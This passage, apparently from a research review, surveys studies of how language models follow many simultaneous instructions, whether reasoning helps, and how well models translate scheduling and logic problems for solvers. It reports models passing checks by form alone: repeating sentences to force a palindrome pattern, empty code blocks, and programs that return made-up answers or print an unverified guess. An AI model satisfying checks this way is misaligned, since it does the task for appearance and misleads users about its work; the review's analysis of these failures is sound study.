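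Avoiding a letter is an exception. It also requires attention to every word, but models given eight or more instructions kept about 95% of their initial pass rate on it. When they did break the ban in the text itself, about 70% of the first violations came in the first fifth of the response. If they were losing track as they wrote, we would expect more of the violations later. The need for tracking is therefore only part of the explanation.

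Passing the check doesn't always require tracking either. One prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and made corrections, but failed with final counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed a pass. Similarly, 82% of the responses that passed an instruction to include a certain number of code blocks contained empty blocks. These answers meet their instructions as written, but they are poor evidence that a model can do so in a text someone would want to read.

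### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing, given to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Planning made almost no difference compared with a control that had the same token limit. In the fitted curves, the pass rate per instruction at eight instructions was 64% both with and without a plan. GPT-5.5's joint success fell below half at seven instructions with planning and at eight without it.

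The token limit mattered more. In this experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro without a plan fell below half at three instructions with the smaller limit and at five with the larger one. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Its published score used the larger limit, while most other models had 4,096. A low score may therefore mean that a model that writes a lot before answering ran out of tokens.

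Errors in the checking programs also affected some scores. One program misread answers to logic puzzles, so DeepSeek's pass rate on them came out as 15% instead of 59%. Vasileva fixed this error before the final analysis, but some correct answers to a sorting puzzle still count as failures because the checking program can't read their format.

In the second remedy, the same three models checked and revised their own answers. Joint success rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude. In the third, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had five attempts at each prompt and succeeded if any attempt met every instruction. Self-correction and retries raised the number of instructions a model could handle by one or two at most.

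If failures were independent, five attempts would have helped more than they did. With a 30% chance of success each time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, while independence predicts 51 to 54. A model that fails on a prompt once will often fail on it again. In practice, retries also need a program that can identify the successful attempt.

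Rewriting the prompt can help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped, and state which should take priority if they conflicted. With 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average pass rate by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but made no significant difference to Sonnet's. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt can also help. Kutomanov cites work by Mittal in which this often restored compliance to 90–100%. It may help less with prompts as short as Vasileva's, where the instructions are already close to the answer.

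### Reasoning before writing

Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied the car wash question) compared models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, using two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer requests with chained, conditional and nested instructions, which programs and a language model grade together. The scores are the share of individual conditions met, not the share of responses that meet all their conditions.

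Thirteen of 14 models did worse with reasoning on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The effect was also small in models trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points below it on ComplexBench, and its extra training could explain these differences.

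Li and colleagues then read the answers and found that reasoning often helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual letter or word requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple condition such as a word limit. After reasoning, models also added helpful material that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

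To explain the losses, the researchers measured the model's attention to the words that state the conditions. For each token of the answer, they averaged the attention weights on those words over all heads and layers. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell more when reasoning had made the answer worse.

This is weak evidence about the cause. Attention weights add up to one, so a trace of several hundred tokens will usually take some weight away from the prompt, even if this does no harm. The trace may also repeat the conditions, where the model can read them. The larger drop in failed cases is more informative, but the researchers didn't test whether restoring the attention would fix the answers.

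They also tried four remedies:

- Adding corrected examples to the prompt made many models much worse. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- Having the model review its answer helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason improved every model on ComplexBench, though it still reasoned more often than it should have.
- Training a separate classifier to make that decision gave the most consistent gains over always reasoning.

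The classifier mostly recovered the performance lost to reasoning. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models with listed scores did at least slightly better when they never reasoned.

Results from later studies are more mixed. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that step-by-step prompts worsened the performance of ordinary models, because their reasoning merely paraphrased the instructions. Reasoning models such as R1 did benefit, and using reinforcement learning to reward other models for meeting the conditions made their reasoning more useful. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found slightly more forgotten instructions when Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 used reasoning, but no consistent increase in other models.

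*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest contrary result. Human experts wrote 402 requests with at least six instructions each, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. The table compares normal and minimal thinking.

| Model | Thinking | Minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.2% |
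| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% | 66.9% |

The language model o3-mini judged these answers, so the absolute scores may be too high. But it judged the answers in both columns, and leniency alone wouldn't favour those written after more thinking.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. It compares the same models on IFEval with thinking on and off, which removes any difference in training. Thinking lowered joint success by 0.6 to 3.5 points in five Qwen3 models, raised it by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and made no difference in a fourth. These net changes are small because gains and losses largely offset each other. In Qwen3, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

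Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions by whether thinking helped or hurt Qwen3's ability to follow them. Thinking helped with instructions that involved counting or coordinating parts of the text, such as reaching a given number of words. It hurt when an instruction required an exact form, such as using no commas or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. The groups were bound to differ on Qwen3 because they were based on its results, so the pattern had to be tested on other models. It held for all four Hunyuan models, with gains of 11 to 20 points on the first group and losses of 5 to 10 on the second. This only partly matches Li and colleagues, who had listed quotation marks among the formats that reasoning helped with.

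Much of the loss on exact forms came from changes in answer length. A longer text has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss in Qwen3 shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on both the model and the mix of instructions. Reasoning will tend to raise scores on benchmarks with many counts and dependencies, and lower them on benchmarks with many bans and exact formats. This trade-off may explain why Vasileva found that planning made no difference on average, although Vasileva didn't report its effect on each kind of instruction.

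## Handing the constraints to a solver

For a timetable or a logic puzzle, programs can search for an answer as well as check it. The model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver searches for an answer, and another program checks that answer against the original conditions. The model still has to state every constraint correctly, but it no longer has to keep track of them all through a long search. For many writing instructions, a short program can check whether a text complies, but the model still has to write the text.

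### From sentences to constraints

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a scheduling task in which James and John need a one-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. James is busy from 11:30 to 12:00 and from 14:30 to 15:00. John has four appointments, which last from 9:30 until 11:00, from 11:30 until 12:00, from 12:30 until 13:30 and from 14:30 until 16:30.

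The only variable is the start time s, in hours. The working day requires s ≥ 9 and s + 1 ≤ 17. For each busy period from a to b, the meeting must end by a or start no earlier than b:

s + 1 ≤ a or s ≥ b.

A solver such as Z3, which extends SAT solving to numbers, can work out the answer from these constraints. John's appointments are enough to settle it:

1. The meeting can't end by 9:30, so it must start at 11:00 or later.
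2. It then can't end by 11:30, so it must start at 12:00 or later.
3. It can't end by 12:30 either, so it must start at 13:30 or later.
4. It must end by 14:30, because starting at 16:30 would take it past 17:00.

The meeting therefore runs from 13:30 to 14:30, which also suits James.

The solver won't misapply a constraint or overlook a possible time, but it works only from what the model wrote. If the model leaves out John's 12:30 appointment, a 12:00 start meets all the remaining constraints, and the solver may return it. If the model writes that the appointment ends at 13:00, the solver may return 13:00. If the model writes "<" instead of "≤" for the appointments at 14:30, no time is left and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. This last error is easier to notice, at least for someone who knows that a solution exists.

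More generally, let R be the set of solutions to the original problem and M the set of solutions to the model's translation of it. If M lies within R, every answer the solver returns is valid, although M may be empty or lack the best solution. If M contains anything outside R, the solver can return a wrong answer without warning. A checking program catches this only if its constraints come from the original problem, not the translation.

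### One hundred problems and three kinds of program

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured how often models get such programs right. Of their 100 problems, 58 require only a valid solution and 42 require the best one. They assembled 4,577 instances of different sizes, but their results cover only the 2,565 that a reference solver could settle within 256 seconds. For each problem, a model wrote one program that had to work on every instance. It could revise the program up to four times if it crashed or ran too slowly, but the tests that prompted these revisions didn't check whether the answers were right.

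The models wrote programs in plain Python, in Python with Google's OR-Tools library, and in MiniZinc, a separate language for stating constraints. In plain Python, they had to write the search themselves. With OR-Tools and MiniZinc, they stated the constraints and left the search to a solver, which was the same for both. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt also asked for an efficient program.

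| Model | Program | Correct | Wrong answer returned | Correct when asked for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python with OR-Tools | 70.2% | 8.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 60.6% | 10.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python with OR-Tools | 71.6% | 10.0% | 72.2% |
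| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 54.4% | 4.4% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 29.1% | 18.7% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python with OR-Tools | 43.9% | 8.4% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 30.0% | 3.8% | 26.9% |

Python with OR-Tools was the most accurate for every model. It beat MiniZinc by 14 to 18 percentage points with the same solver, so the difference came from what the models wrote. The models have probably seen far more Python than MiniZinc in training. MiniZinc programs often returned nothing within the time limit. The answers they did return were right about 90% of the time, though these may have been mainly for easier instances.

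Plain Python failed silently most often, although for Gemini the difference from OR-Tools was tiny. The paper's appendix lists more wrong answers for DeepSeek than the table does, but the ranking is the same. Some programs returned a made-up answer when their search ran out of steps. In a puzzle about packing small squares into a large one, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every square in the same corner. A DeepSeek program with the comment "hope for the best" listed the cells of a chessboard row by row.

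With OR-Tools, most of the wrong answers came from the translation. Wang and colleagues examined 750 of them, from 12 problems, and assigned each problem's errors to a main cause:

- In 38% of cases, the model had left out one or two constraints from a long description.
- In 36%, it had written its answer in a form that the checker interpreted differently.
- In 16%, it had treated the problem as a more familiar one. Two models required a shopper to visit every city, as in the travelling salesman problem, although the description allowed some to be skipped.
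- In 10%, it had misread a special value, for example by taking a fuel cost of 0 to mean that no road existed.

Some of the format errors stem as much from the benchmark as from the models. In a kidney exchange problem, all three models marked an unmatched patient by pointing the patient's entry to itself. The checker rejected this, but the problem description apparently didn't specify how to record unmatched patients.

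### The heuristic trap

Asking for efficiency changed the two stronger models' accuracy by at most 3.6 points in either direction, but DeepSeek lost 7.4 points with OR-Tools. The median speed-up was only 3% to 12%, and many instances ran more slowly.

Wang and colleagues call the underlying pattern a "heuristic trap", in which a model tries to speed up a program with a shortcut it hasn't shown to be safe. For example, a program for James and John's meeting would run faster if it tried only start times on the hour, but it would miss 13:30 and report that no time works. In plain Python, DeepSeek used random choices in 37% of its programs and limited the number of search steps in 12%. Of the programs with such a limit, 42% lost at least five points of accuracy compared with the ordinary prompt. With OR-Tools, models sometimes told the solver to ignore values beyond a bound they hadn't proved.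 On problems where DeepSeek did this, its accuracy fell by 6.7 points on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose by 2.8 on problems where it did the same.

A correct rewrite of the constraints can still slow the solver down. In a problem about queens and knights on a chessboard, a new version of the constraints allowed the same solutions but gave the solver much more to process. The solver ran out of time on an instance of size 38, whereas with the original program it had solved instances up to size 52 within 14 seconds.

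The experiment doesn't show that models fall into this trap unprompted, because the efficiency prompt for the Python programs told models to "use heuristics whenever possible" and to avoid exhaustive search as the main approach. But the plain Python programs that returned made-up answers came from the ordinary prompt, which asked only for a correct solver, so models sometimes abandon exact search without being told to.

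### Solving the problem before writing the program

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found that reasoning models usually try to solve a problem before handing it to a solver, though they don't need to. In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Cy must be seated in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. To write the program, a model only has to define a chair number for each person and state the constraints. If it also tries Ann in chair 1, Bob in 2 and Cy in 3 in its trace, it is doing work that the solver is there to do.

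The researchers collected 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning a day of visits to friends, solving logic grid puzzles and stacking blocks. Another language model labelled the traces, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of paragraphs. By the model's labels, 85% of traces contained solver-like text, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

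Most programs then recomputed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) reused some or all of the trace's answer. For example, a program for the seating problem might fix Ann in chair 1 or print the finished arrangement. Only 47 programs printed a finished answer, and 40 of those came from GPT-OSS on a single task.

Such a program passes a test of its output whenever the trace's answer is right, even though no solver has checked that answer. When the trace's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too. Of the 84 programs that did their own search in such cases, 32% gave a correct answer, but 37 reached the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either the trace or the program.

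The amount of solver-like text had no measurable effect on accuracy. Among traces for the same problem, a ten-point increase in the share of solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point increase in accuracy (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2). But traces with no such text led to correct programs less often, mainly because more of those programs crashed.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the extra work was unnecessary. On the two scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with labels such as "Person1" and "T3", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Solver-like text fell by 97%, whereas warnings in the prompt had cut it by only 15% to 23% across all tasks. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. The labels also prevent the program from printing a ready-made answer, but they suit only problems whose values are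 easy to separate from their structure. They didn't always save tokens, since Qwen wrote 54% more reasoning per problem with them.

### Text and solvers on the same problems

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two approaches. A model received facts and rules in English and had to say whether a statement was true, false or undetermined. It either reasoned step by step in text or translated everything into logic for a solver, with one attempt and no corrections. The table gives accuracy on program-generated problems by the number of steps in the shortest proof.

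| Steps | Reasoning in text | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

From the shortest proofs to the longest, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 73.7% with a solver and from 95.3% to 59.3% with reasoning in text. The two approaches were almost equally accurate on proofs of up to five steps. On three established benchmarks, a solver also changed the average accuracy of four strong models by less than one percentage point. In 2023, a solver had raised GPT-4's accuracy on two of these benchmarks by about 12 points, so models have since become much better at short deductions in text.

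The overall scores don't show how badly text did on the longest proofs. It still recognized 94% of the undetermined statements, but only 43% of the true ones and 29% of the false ones. With a solver, the figures were 98%, 58% and 56%. A model that fails to find a proof naturally answers "undetermined", and so does a solver when a mistranslated rule has broken the proof. The solver itself makes no more mistakes on 17 steps than on two. Accuracy with the solver fell because longer problems gave the model more chances to define a term inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing.

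Wang, Seggoju and Paschke describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound because the problems were built from formal logic, which may make them unusually easy to translate back. The translation prompts also included three worked examples, while the text prompts had none. A model that translates poorly can lose far more accuracy through translation errors than it gains from the solver. On one of the established benchmarks, GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% when reasoning in text and 45.0% with a solver.

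On planning problems, models often did better by answering in text than by writing a program. In a 2025 study, Amonkar and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on scheduling, trip planning and logic grid puzzles. Writing a program did worse in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task (the paper's own breakdown adds up to 16). Programs were also less accurate on larger problems. In 10 of 12 combinations, their accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half their accuracy on the fifth with the fewest.

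The researchers read 80 faulty programs and found that most had stated a constraint wrongly, often by copying a time incorrectly. Their trip planning task, on which programs consistently did worse than text, also relies on an unstated convention. One problem asks for four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, within seven days. The stays add up to nine days, so a literal translation has no solution. The plan works only if a travel day counts towards both cities, with Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The prompt's sample answer only hints at this. As in the car wash question, the model has to supply a missing premise, which a solver can't do.

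### Conditions that resist formalization

Some conditions have no exact formal version. A moderation policy might ban messages that target an ethnic or other group and that are biased or violent, but no formula defines bias. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) divide the work. A language model judges each condition separately, and a solver combines the judgments according to the policy's logic, for example

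banned = group ∧ (bias ∨ violence).

They tested this system, Logitext, on ten classification tasks, five of them legal, and compared it with ordinary prompts and prompts that had the model write a program. The program-writing prompts did worse than the ordinary ones on nine of the ten tasks. Logitext did better than ordinary prompting on seven, but two of its three losses were large. On one legal task, about whether a company discloses certain checks on its suppliers, it scored 33%, against 72% for ordinary prompting.

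Oh and colleagues trace such losses mainly to wrong judgments on single conditions. A model reading the whole document sometimes reached the right decision despite misjudging one of the conditions when asked about it separately. In other cases, the formal version listed examples as requirements. Dividing a text into conditions can therefore discard information that helps a model interpret the text.

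When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-5 for every combination of true and false conditions that would satisfy a policy, it missed more than 99% of those a solver found. Part of the reason must be the length of the list, since 21 conditions have about two million combinations.

### Prompts that list and check constraints

A simpler alternative is to keep the work in text but make the model check each constraint explicitly. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRIME* on the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for N queens on an N-by-N chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. They listed the three constraints in the prompt, told the model to check each candidate square against every queen already on the board, specified the answer format and gave worked examples. Average accuracy over seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters rose from 37.4% to 90.0%. The smallest model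 improved most, from 24.3% to 83.8%.

The task was much easier than the full puzzle, because all the queens but one were already in place. If the queens in the first three rows of a four-by-four board stand in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last one must go in column 3. Only one column is ever free, so a model can answer correctly without checking diagonals and never has to undo a choice. Even so, accuracy with the better prompt fell from 97.7% on the smallest boards to 79.4% on boards with 12 rows.

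Xu and colleagues changed the whole prompt at once, so the gain may come as much from the worked examples or the answer format as from the checking. They also built a larger system that checks every step and goes back after a violation. This system raised average accuracy on 86 tasks from 26.8% to 93.8%, and they credit the repeated checking with most of the gain. It also uses extra training and a vote among several attempts, so its results are weak evidence of what a prompt can do by itself.
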